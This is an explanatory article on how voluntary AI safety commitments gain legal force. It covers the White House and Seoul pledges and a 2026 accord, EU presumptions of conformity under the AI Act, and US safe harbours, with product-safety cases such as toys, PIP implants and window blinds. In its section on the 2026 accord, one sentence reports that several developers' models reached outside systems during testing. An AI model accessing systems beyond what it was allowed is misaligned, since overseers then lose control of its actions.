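# How Voluntary AI Safety Codes Become Legally Binding

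## Voluntary AI safety commitments and the ways law can make them bind

A voluntary AI safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to test, protect, report on or hold back its models in ways that no statute requires. Since 2023 the leading developers have made several sets of these promises, mostly at the request of governments. A company that breaks one may damage its reputation and perhaps lose some customers, but it faces legal consequences only if a legislature, regulator or court has attached them to the promise. Lawyers developed the tools for this long before anyone applied them to AI, mainly in product safety, corporate governance and consumer protection. Officials in the European Union and the United States now use several of them on AI developers.

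### What developers have promised since 2023

The first major set of promises to a government dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the Biden White House eight commitments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the wording at length. The companies promised red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts attack a model to find dangerous behaviour, including biological, chemical and cyber risks. They promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, develop watermarks or similar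 marks for AI-made sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. They made two looser commitments, to research the risks of AI to society and to help with large problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

The July commitments covered only generative models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so they did not apply to a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September wording set the threshold at the company's own best model instead, which mostly closed that gap. The signatories also said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force, so they were temporary from the start. The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments alone.

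In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul ("frontier" means the most capable models at the time). Signatories from outside the United States included Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. The British government's page for the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), had added further signatories by February 2025. Wang and colleagues group the contents under better risk management, accountability and transparency. These categories are broad, but two of the commitments were more concrete. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, each company agreed to publish a safety framework, and to define levels of "intolerable" risk and not develop or deploy a model that exceeded them.

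A safety framework is a developer's own published document on how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. Some companies began writing them in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of these documents, lists their usual contents: how the company will test for severe risks, secure the model, safeguard its deployment, and hold itself to account. A framework matters more to a lawyer than a joint statement does, because a single company writes it about its own models, sometimes in enough detail that an outsider can point to a specific sentence and ask whether the company did what it wrote.

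The most recent set of promises came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI of every kind.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

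- Each company should run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in deployment. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working.
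- An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and see that the company fixes what they find.

The line about hacking had an obvious cause. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached outside systems during testing.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution", Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The accord has no penalty clause and creates no new regulatory requirement, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced an enforcement mechanism. He also noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission when he named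 the agencies that would deal with bad actors. The FTC polices misleading claims to consumers and might one day have to decide whether the accord is such a claim.

At the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. At the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path to a self-regulatory standard, though with questions outstanding. Despite their disagreement, both assume that the companies will write the details.

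The White House supplied some of that detail on 3 December 2026, when it announced dates after its AI task force met the six companies (xAI is now listed under its parent, SpaceX). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists five items. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The fifth item is less firm. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing their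 work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet started the audit.

### How well companies kept promises nobody enforced

The fullest evidence concerns the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase from the White House text. One indicator, for instance, is whether a company limits access to its model weights to people whose jobs require it. They searched the sixteen companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024, including blog posts, technical reports, product policies and safety frameworks, and ignored leaks and press coverage. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

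The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. The gap was wider between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, which averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies, which averaged 40.7%. Results also varied widely by subject. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is similar to advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

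A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove a breach. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security for its model weights has some reason not to disclose it. The low scores for weight security are therefore the hardest to interpret. The paper's text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero for weight security and gives an average of 17%, but the detailed scores give Palantir full marks and an average of 22.9%. This discrepancy changes the September group's overall average by only about one point.

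Other features of the method push scores up. A company that made no image or audio models could get the four points for watermarking without doing anything. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories did better because their ordinary business already fitted the text, in which case part of the 69% reflects which companies signed rather than what the commitments achieved.

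The vague promises cause trouble for the companies as well as for the graders. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws, as proof that it had kept the promise on outside reporting. It did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems, so the researchers withheld the point. The White House text sets no test for satisfactory performance, so no one can really say whether Salesforce or the researchers were right. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit the particular company's business and let the public verify performance. By that standard, the 2026 accord does better on dates than its predecessor but looks weak on verification, because the auditors' reports go to a board committee and none of the four layers, as Mascellino lists them, includes publication.

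The evidence on the other promises is thinner but similar. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twenty companies that had pledged to publish a safety framework and twelve that had published one, though it does not date the count. Neither figure measures whether companies followed their frameworks. Overall, companies have kept their promises partially and unevenly, and have done better where a promise was easy to keep or good for business. That is a reason to want some legal backing, though it would be a stronger one if the graders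 could have examined the companies' internal practices.

### The legal ideas behind the devices

A voluntary code is a set of rules that a firm may choose to follow but that no law by itself requires it to adopt. For example, the cafés on one street might draw up a charter promising to answer every complaint within a week. If a café declined to sign, or signed and then took a month to answer, no official would step in. Food hygiene law, by contrast, imposes a binding duty. A café must store its chicken safely whether or not it ever agreed to, and an inspector can fine it or shut it down if it doesn't.

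The burden of proof determines which side loses when there isn't enough evidence to decide a case. For example, a landlord may want to keep a tenant's deposit because of a stained carpet, though neither of them took photographs on moving day. The tenant gets the money back if the landlord has to prove that the tenant made the stain, but not if the tenant has to prove otherwise. This matters for AI because the developer holds nearly all the records of how it trained and tested a model. An outsider who carries the burden may lose a case that they would have won with the developer's files.

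Legislators and judges can ease that difficulty with a rebuttable presumption. Once one side proves a certain fact, the court also accepts a second fact unless the other side disproves it. For example, if a sender shows that she posted a correctly addressed letter, many courts will presume that it arrived, and an addressee who denies receiving it has to bring some evidence. A presumption of conformity applies the same idea to products and firms. Once a manufacturer shows that it met a recognised standard, the authorities presume that it met the law's requirements unless someone shows otherwise.

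Compliance with a standard can be checked more precisely than compliance with a code. A standard for bicycle helmets fixes how far a laboratory drops the helmet and how hard a blow may reach the dummy head inside, and the helmet passes or fails. A cycling club's code might ask members to ride considerately in a group, and two members can disagree in good faith about whether somebody did. Specialist standards bodies write most standards through formal procedures, while a trade association, a regulator or a single company can write a code. Some standards cover management processes, however, and some codes contain measurable rules. AI safety has many codes but few tests like the one for helmets. The White House commitments of 2023 and 2026 and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are all codes by this definition.

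### The devices compared

The law can give force to a firm's promise or code in two ways. It can offer the firm a benefit for following a code or standard, usually one that others wrote, and a firm that doesn't follow it loses only that benefit. Presumptions of conformity work this way, as do statutory defences, including safe harbours, which shield a firm from some or all liability if it followed a named standard. The law can also make a firm liable for departing from its own commitments. Examples include laws that hold a developer to its published safety framework, such as California's SB 53, and the much older rules against misleading consumers and investors.

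A comply-or-explain rule fits neither group well. It requires a company to follow a code's provision or state publicly that it does not, and why, but it doesn't limit how often the company may depart from the code.

| Device | What triggers it | Who enforces it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity | The firm meets a recognised standard | Regulators | Loss of the presumption; the firm must show compliance another way |
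| Statutory defence or safe harbour | Someone brings a case against a firm that followed a named standard | Courts | Loss of the shield, leaving ordinary liability |
| Comply or explain | A code covers the company | Mainly shareholders, with a regulator behind them | Investor pressure; possible sanctions for a missing or false statement |
| Law on a firm's own framework | The firm departs from the framework it published | Usually a state attorney general | Civil penalties |
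| Consumer deception | A statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers on something that matters to their choice | Consumer agencies, attorneys general, sometimes customers | Court orders, refunds, penalties |
| Investor deception | A misleading statement that matters to investors | Securities regulators and shareholders | Damages, penalties |

"Breach" means different things in these rows. A manufacturer that ignores a recognised standard may still have acted lawfully if its product is safe for other reasons, but a developer that departs from a framework the law requires it to follow has broken the law even if its model turns out to be harmless.

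### A sample pledge

A hypothetical case makes the devices easier to compare. A developer states on its website, "Before releasing any model we rate high-risk, we will publish a report on its safeguards." Months later, it rates a new model high-risk and releases it without publishing a report.

The sample pledge is well drafted by the standards of such pledges. It states what the developer will do and when, and anyone can check online whether a report exists. Its weak points are the words "we rate", which let the developer decide whether the pledge applies, and "a report", which sets no minimum length or content. A developer could have avoided the obligation by rating the model medium-risk, or met it only in form by publishing an empty report on the morning of release. This developer gave the model the rating that required a report and then published nothing.

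## Presumption of conformity and its record in product safety

The European Union has relied on presumptions of conformity since 1985, when its member states stopped trying to write every technical detail of product safety into legislation. *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the European Commission's official manual for the system, calls the earlier method the "Old Approach". Under it, governments had to agree on specifications product by product, and a single one sometimes took a decade. Since 1985, EU legislators have set safety goals, and private standards bodies have worked out how manufacturers can meet them. The AI Act uses the same arrangement for high-risk AI systems, so the record with toys, lawnmowers and breast implants gives some idea of what to expect.

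### A toy's route to the shop

Suppose a company wants to sell a wooden dog on wheels that one-year-olds pull by a string. The Toy Safety Directive of 2009 sets goals that every toy must meet, which EU law calls essential requirements. One is that a toy for children under three must not have parts small enough to swallow or inhale, including parts that come loose. The directive does not specify how small that is, or how hard a child might tug at a wheel. A new Toy Safety Regulation will replace the directive in August 2030, but it also sets the goals in law and leaves the measurements to standards.

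The measurements come from a harmonised standard, which the Commission requests from one of three European standards bodies: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical goods) or ETSI (for telecommunications). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, the Commission first refines the request with the standards bodies and other interested groups. Representatives of EU governments then approve it, and the standards body formally accepts it. A committee of experts, many of them from the industry concerned, drafts the standard. National standards bodies collect comments on the draft in a public "enquiry" and normally vote on the final text.

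The main result for the toy dog is a standard called EN 71-1. A laboratory pulls on each wheel with a force of up to 90 newtons, roughly the weight of a nine-kilogram child. If a wheel comes off, the technician puts it in a small cylinder just under 32 millimetres wide, which stands in for a young child's throat. If the wheel fits entirely inside, the toy fails.

The standard gains special legal effect only once the Commission has checked it against the law and cited its reference in the EU's Official Journal, not when the standards body publishes it. Authorities then presume that a toy meeting the standard also meets the essential requirements the standard covers. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, a note from the German body that represents workplace safety interests in standard-setting, warns that even a cited standard may not cover everything. EN 71-1, for example, does not cover the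 dog's paint, because other standards deal with chemicals.

The company itself can now assess the toy dog's hazards, run the tests, put together a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and print the CE mark on the toy. No official looks at the toy before it goes on sale. The CE mark on a toy like this is the manufacturer's own claim of conformity, though many shoppers take it for a government seal of approval.

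National authorities check products later, through market surveillance. *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025), a guide for these authorities, takes its definition from a 2019 EU regulation, which covers both the checks and the measures taken against products that fail. An inspector might buy the toy dog and send it to a laboratory. If a wheel snaps off and fits in the cylinder, the dog never met the standard, so the presumption of conformity does not apply. If the dog passes every test but is dangerous anyway, the authority can still act, but it has to show the danger. It can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall the toy, and it notifies the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, EU law treats the measure as justified and the other countries must act too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides.

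If a standard is itself deficient, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission can withdraw or restrict the standard's citation. In 2007 the Commission restricted the citation of EN 71-1 because the standard's pull test for suction cups on toy darts and other projectiles did not adequately address the risk of asphyxiation. It removed the presumption of conformity on that point and left the rest of the standard in place.

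### What happens to a company that ignores the standard

The directive doesn't require the company to use EN 71-1. If the company doesn't use it, it must prove by other means that no part of the dog can choke a child. It also loses the right to certify the toy on its own. A notified body, a testing organisation approved by a national government, must examine a specimen of the toy and issue a certificate. This adds expense and delay, and the notified body may well use the cylinder anyway.

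Other product laws are less strict. A manufacturer of household electrical goods can depart from the standard and still certify itself, as long as its technical file explains how its own design meets each requirement. Most companies still follow the standard, partly to avoid writing that explanation. They also do so because retailers write standards into their purchasing contracts, laboratories sell tests based on them, and inspectors judge every product against them. A company with a better design has to persuade each of these groups separately, which is often not worth the effort, especially for a small firm.

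This pressure makes the device attractive to legislators, who get detailed rules that nearly everyone follows without having to write them or defend them in a parliament. It is also why people who lose out under a standard have gone to court to ask who is responsible for it.

### What the EU courts have said about standards

The case of Fra.bo, an Italian manufacturer of copper fittings for water and gas pipes, shows that a voluntary scheme can effectively close a market. The DVGW, a private German association, had certified the company's fittings. It then began requiring the rubber seal to survive 3,000 hours in water at 110 degrees Celsius, and cancelled the certificate when Fra.bo did not show that its seal had passed. German law presumed that certified fittings were acceptable, and hardly any German customer would buy others. The DVGW argued that EU rules on the free movement of goods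 bound governments, not private associations. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that the rules did apply, because the association in effect decided which fittings could enter the German market. The ruling concerned a national scheme, but its economic reasoning readily applies to harmonised standards.

*James Elliott* (2016) dealt with a harmonised standard directly. An Irish builder had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone containing pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and moisture, and the building cracked. The supply contract referred to an Irish standard that implemented a European one. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret a harmonised standard. The Court answered that it did, because such a standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, even though a private body wrote it. The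 Court also held that the presumption did not settle whether the stone was good enough under the contract. A manufacturer can therefore meet a standard, sell its product lawfully and still lose a claim for damages, which is weaker protection than some US states' safe harbours give firms.

In *Global Garden Products* (2017), an Italian company challenged the Commission's decision to back a Latvian ban on its lawnmower. The General Court, the lower of the two main EU courts, dismissed the challenge. It treated citation in the Official Journal as the act that gives a standard its legal effect, and accepted that a manufacturer that does not follow the standard may prove in some other way that its machine is safe.

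Standards bodies claim copyright in their standards and fund themselves partly by selling copies. But if standards are part of the law, people should presumably be able to read them without paying. In 2018, Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal documents online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against it, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because citizens need to know the rules a product must satisfy.

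Industry has resisted this line of cases. Bitkom's *Revision of the Blue Guide* (2020), a position paper from the German digital industry association, argued that the presumption comes from publication of the reference, not from the standard, and that *James Elliott* was a special case about construction products. The first point is right and matches the lawnmower ruling, but the second has looked much weaker since 2024, when the Court applied the same reasoning to toy standards. Under these cases, a standard is voluntary for the manufacturer but counts as law for most other purposes. The more it counts as law, the more carefully the Commission has to read it before citing it, which delays citation.

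### How well the system has worked

The most common complaint is already how long standards take. The Commission puts the average development time at six years, EUbusiness reported in *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that it expects to cut the average to four years. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, allow interim documents to support conformity while the full standard is being developed, and make more room for specifications from outside the official bodies. It would also give the public free access to the standards, as the courts now require. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to any of it. A six-year wait does little harm for wooden toys, whose choking hazards stay the same, but it is much worse for AI, where products change several times a year.

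When the Commission proposed tougher market surveillance in December 2017, it reported that 32% of the toys authorities had inspected did not meet EU requirements, along with 40% of personal protective equipment, 47% of construction products and 58% of electronics. These rates don't apply to everything on sale, because inspectors look for goods they already suspect. A product can also fail because of a missing label or incomplete paperwork. Still, a third of inspected toys is a lot for a system that has been in place for decades.

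Many of the worst products come from sellers who take no interest in the presumption. In 2024 Toy Industries of Europe, a trade association, reported that it had bought more than a hundred toys from third-party sellers on online marketplaces and that 80% failed EU safety requirements. The association represents established manufacturers who compete with those sellers, so its sample may be biased. The pattern is still plausible, because a presumption of conformity rewards a company for doing the work properly, and that reward matters only if the company expects somebody to ask for proof.

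The Commission's own evaluation of the framework, published in 2022, found the common rules broadly effective and useful to businesses, but less suited to refurbished goods and to products that change through software after sale. Neither the evaluation nor the inspection figures can show how many injuries the presumption prevents. Every member state adopted the system at the same time, which leaves no good comparison group, and nobody has separated the effect of the standards from that of the safety laws behind them.

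### The PIP breast implants

Self-certification is an obvious weak point, but the system's most notorious failure involved a product with an outside certifier. Breast implants belong to the highest risk class of medical devices, so manufacturers cannot approve their own. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, had approval from its notified body, the large German testing group TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its files. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, about 300,000 to 400,000 women around the world had received PIP implants, which ruptured more often than other brands.

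TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. The auditors reviewed the company's quality system, and its documentation looked fine. They did not examine the company's purchasing records or order tests on finished implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that the medical devices directive did not impose a general duty on a notified body to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records. A notified body did have to take every necessary step once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court left national law to set the conditions under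 which a careless certifier owes patients compensation. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. French courts have been harder on TÜV Rheinland, and the Paris appeal court found it negligent in May 2021.

So the same certifier, on much the same facts, was liable in one country and not in another. That is a poor result for patients, and it gives certifiers conflicting signals about how thoroughly to check. The EU responded to the scandal with its 2017 regulation on medical devices, which requires notified bodies to test samples and to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. TÜV Rheinland's defence that PIP had deceived it too was true, but a certifier that announces its visits and checks only the documents it is given will mostly catch honest mistakes rather than fraud.

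### The American rule that puts voluntary standards first

In the United States, a voluntary standard can prevent the regulator from making a binding rule. Congress amended the Consumer Product Safety Act in 1981 so that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must rely on a voluntary standard when the standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury and manufacturers are likely to comply with it substantially. To write a mandatory standard, the CPSC must find that one of these conditions fails, that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome rule would be enough.

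There is a decent argument for relying on voluntary standards, because industry knows its products and a standard that companies already follow protects people sooner than a rule that spends years in court. The danger is that an industry can hold off regulation with a barely adequate standard, improving it slightly whenever a binding rule looks likely.

Window blinds are the usual example. Loops and long cords on blinds strangle about nine young children a year in the United States, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The manufacturers' association published its first voluntary standard in 1996 and revised it several times. Safety groups petitioned for a mandatory rule in 2013. Until 2018, the voluntary standard did not require ready-made blinds to be cordless or to keep their cords short or out of reach, and even then it allowed long cords on custom-made blinds. The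 CPSC concluded that the standard did not adequately deal with custom blinds, and in November 2022 it issued a binding rule for them.

The manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule in September 2023. The court held that the CPSC had not let the public comment on the incident data behind the rule, had made errors in weighing costs against benefits, and had chosen an arbitrary start date. The duty to defer to voluntary standards did not itself defeat the rule, but it had helped to delay it for a long time, and Congress had added the cost-benefit test in the same 1981 reform. Meanwhile, the manufacturers had tightened their own standard again, and since June 2024 it has excluded free-hanging operating cords from custom blinds as well. Defenders of the American approach can say that the voluntary process eventually worked, but it took 28 years, and the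 biggest improvements came after the CPSC had begun work on a binding rule.

For toys, by contrast, Congress made the existing voluntary standard, ASTM F963, mandatory. It passed the law in August 2008, after American companies had recalled millions of toys in 2007, many of them because of lead paint, and the standard became binding in February 2009. Private experts still write the standard. When the standards organisation revises it, the new version becomes law after 180 days unless the CPSC rejects it.

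The CPSC counted 172 toy recalls in the 2008 financial year, 50 in 2009 and 34 in 2011. The standard can take only part of the credit, because the same law tightened the limits on lead and required independent laboratories to test children's products, and 2008 was an unusually bad year to start from. Lead paint on toys had been illegal since 1978, so the original problem was more a lack of checking than a lack of rules. The episode does show that a legislature can make a mature voluntary standard compulsory in about six months, which was possible here because the standard already existed and much of the industry used it.

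### Harmonised standards under the AI Act

European legislators had no such standard for AI, but Article 40 of the AI Act copies the toy system for high-risk AI, which includes software for screening job applicants and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission applies the presumption to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system that conforms to only part of a cited standard gets the presumption for that part.

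Ignoring the standards has lighter consequences under the Act than it does for toys. For most stand-alone uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, a provider can assess its own system whether or not it follows a standard. A provider that doesn't follow one only has to show compliance with its own evidence if an authority asks. The main exception is biometric systems, whose providers must go to a notified body if they don't apply the standards in full.

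The larger problem has been a lack of standards to follow. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and then missed a new deadline of August 2025, which the Commission set when it revised the request in June 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, instead gives the new deadline as August 2026. CEN and CENELEC had published one of the standards by then. In fairness to the drafters, the original timetable allowed less than two years for work that takes six on average, in a field with few settled tests.

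In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted measures that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. A small group would finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have them ready by the end of 2026. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could also skip the final vote, and the committee would then deal with the enquiry comments in the next edition. Skipping the vote saves months, but a first edition can then give companies a legal presumption of conformity before the committee has addressed known criticisms of it.

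Only one standard has been published and cited in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, which sets requirements for AI providers' quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. The others are still in progress. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists them as of July. The draft texts and catalogue entries for CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282* (all 2026) add some dates.

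| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft sent to enquiry, 28 May 2026; publication listed for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development |
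| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft text dated July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment framework | In development |

It is natural to finish a quality management standard first, because companies in many industries already use similar ones. But this kind of standard is the least like the cylinder and the 90-newton pull, which test the product itself. It can require a provider to have a procedure for testing its system, but the system can still be bad even if the procedure is excellent. PIP's certifier, for example, had approved its quality system. Until the other drafts are ready, providers have no cited standard for most of what Articles 9 to 15 require of the AI system itself.

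The delay has already changed the law. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Commission at first wanted to tie the start to the availability of standards, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. That would have spared companies from having to comply without guidance, but it would also have let industry experts on the drafting committees delay their own employers' obligations by working slowly. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

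Those dates may still be tight. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If the logging standard appears on its listed date in May 2027 and moves at the same speed, providers will have roughly three months to use it before the first duties begin. If the standards come late or fall short, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption. Officials would then have to do the technical work that the 1985 reform was meant to spare them.

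Who writes these standards has also caused some unease. An organisation that had studied the AI committee complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In a letter of 30 April 2026, the Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), arranged for her staff to ask the Commission whether it had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies. She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's (2026) reply. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nonetheless asked the Commission to ensure that the drafting became more transparent. Who writes the standards matters more for AI than for toys, because experts can measure the width of a child's throat, but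 a standard on bias or human oversight involves choices about how much unfairness or risk is acceptable.

A company's own promise, such as the sample pledge of a safeguards report, is not a harmonised standard, so keeping or breaking it does not affect the presumption of conformity. Article 40 could in principle cover general-purpose models, but European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested a standard for them by October 2026 and was pointing developers to the EU code, which gives no presumption. Even if a cited standard later required such a report, a developer could still omit it and try to prove that its safeguards met the law.

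## Statutory defences, reversed burdens of proof and codes that bind once signed

A manufacturer that meets an EU standard can still lose when a customer sues for damages, as the Irish dispute over crushed stone showed. Several American states offer more protection, shielding companies from some lawsuits if they follow a recognised code. In Britain, employers who depart from a code must prove that they obeyed the law in some other way. In Australia, the government can make a voluntary code legally binding on any company that signs it.

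### Ohio's defence for companies that lose data

Under a law Ohio passed in 2018, a company sued after hackers steal personal data can escape liability if it followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The recognised frameworks in the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* include the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and the international ISO 27000 family.

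This is an affirmative defence, which the Ohio Legislature explains as a factor that frees defendants from liability if they prove it. Suppose hackers steal the customer records of an online shoe shop and the customers sue for negligence. The shop must produce its programme and show that staff followed it and that it suited the shop's size, the sensitivity of the data and the cost of better tools. If the shop succeeds, the negligence claim fails. The defence covers only torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), so a customer whose contract promised better security can still sue for breach of contract.

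When a standards body revises a framework, the law sensibly gives companies a year to adopt the new version. NIST published a major revision of its cybersecurity framework in February 2024, so a company that still relied on the old version in March 2025 could no longer use the defence.

The defence's weak point is proof, because NIST's framework describes good practice in general terms and has no pass mark. The two sides will probably each hire an expert and disagree about whether the shop "reasonably conformed". That makes it hard to end a case early, which is what a defendant most wants. No reported ruling appears to have excused a company under the Ohio law in its first eight years. This may mean the defence is hard to use, or only that most data-breach cases settle or fail on other grounds. No one seems to have measured whether Ohio companies now protect data better than companies elsewhere.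 Utah and Iowa copied the idea anyway, and Connecticut adopted a milder version that protects companies only from punitive damages.

An older Texas law gives a better idea of how courts treat such rules, though it rewards compliance with binding federal standards, not voluntary ones. Since 2003, Texas courts have presumed that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met a federal safety standard covering the risk that caused the injury. In *Wright v. Ford* (2007), the parents of a three-year-old killed by a reversing Ford Expedition lost their case after the judge told the jury about this presumption. The car had met the federal standard on mirrors, and the appeal court upheld the instruction. *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014) concerned an airbag that failed to inflate in a fatal crash. Kia had met the federal standard on protecting occupants, but the Texas Supreme Court held that the presumption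 did not apply because the standard did not govern the alleged fault, a bad electrical connection. Such a presumption therefore protects manufacturers only against claims about risks that the standard covers. This would seriously limit a similar rule for AI, where few standards address specific faults.

### How Texas and Colorado applied the idea to AI

Texas passed a general AI law in 2025 that took effect in January 2026. Among other things, it forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. The state attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't fix.

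Under the law, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and also substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Lawyers often describe this as a safe harbour for companies that follow NIST's AI risk framework, but following a framework is not enough on its own. A company that discovers the violation through red-teaming or a complaint doesn't need to follow a framework at all. The defence also fits oddly with the law's prohibitions on intentional harm, because a company that intends harm usually knows about it before any internal review. It may be more useful to a company whose employee misused a system without the managers' knowledge.

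NIST's profile has the same problem as its cybersecurity framework. It suggests more than 200 actions, and the Texas law doesn't specify how many amount to substantial compliance. A developer that broke the sample pledge would lose the defence only if a court decided that publishing a safeguards report was essential to following the profile.

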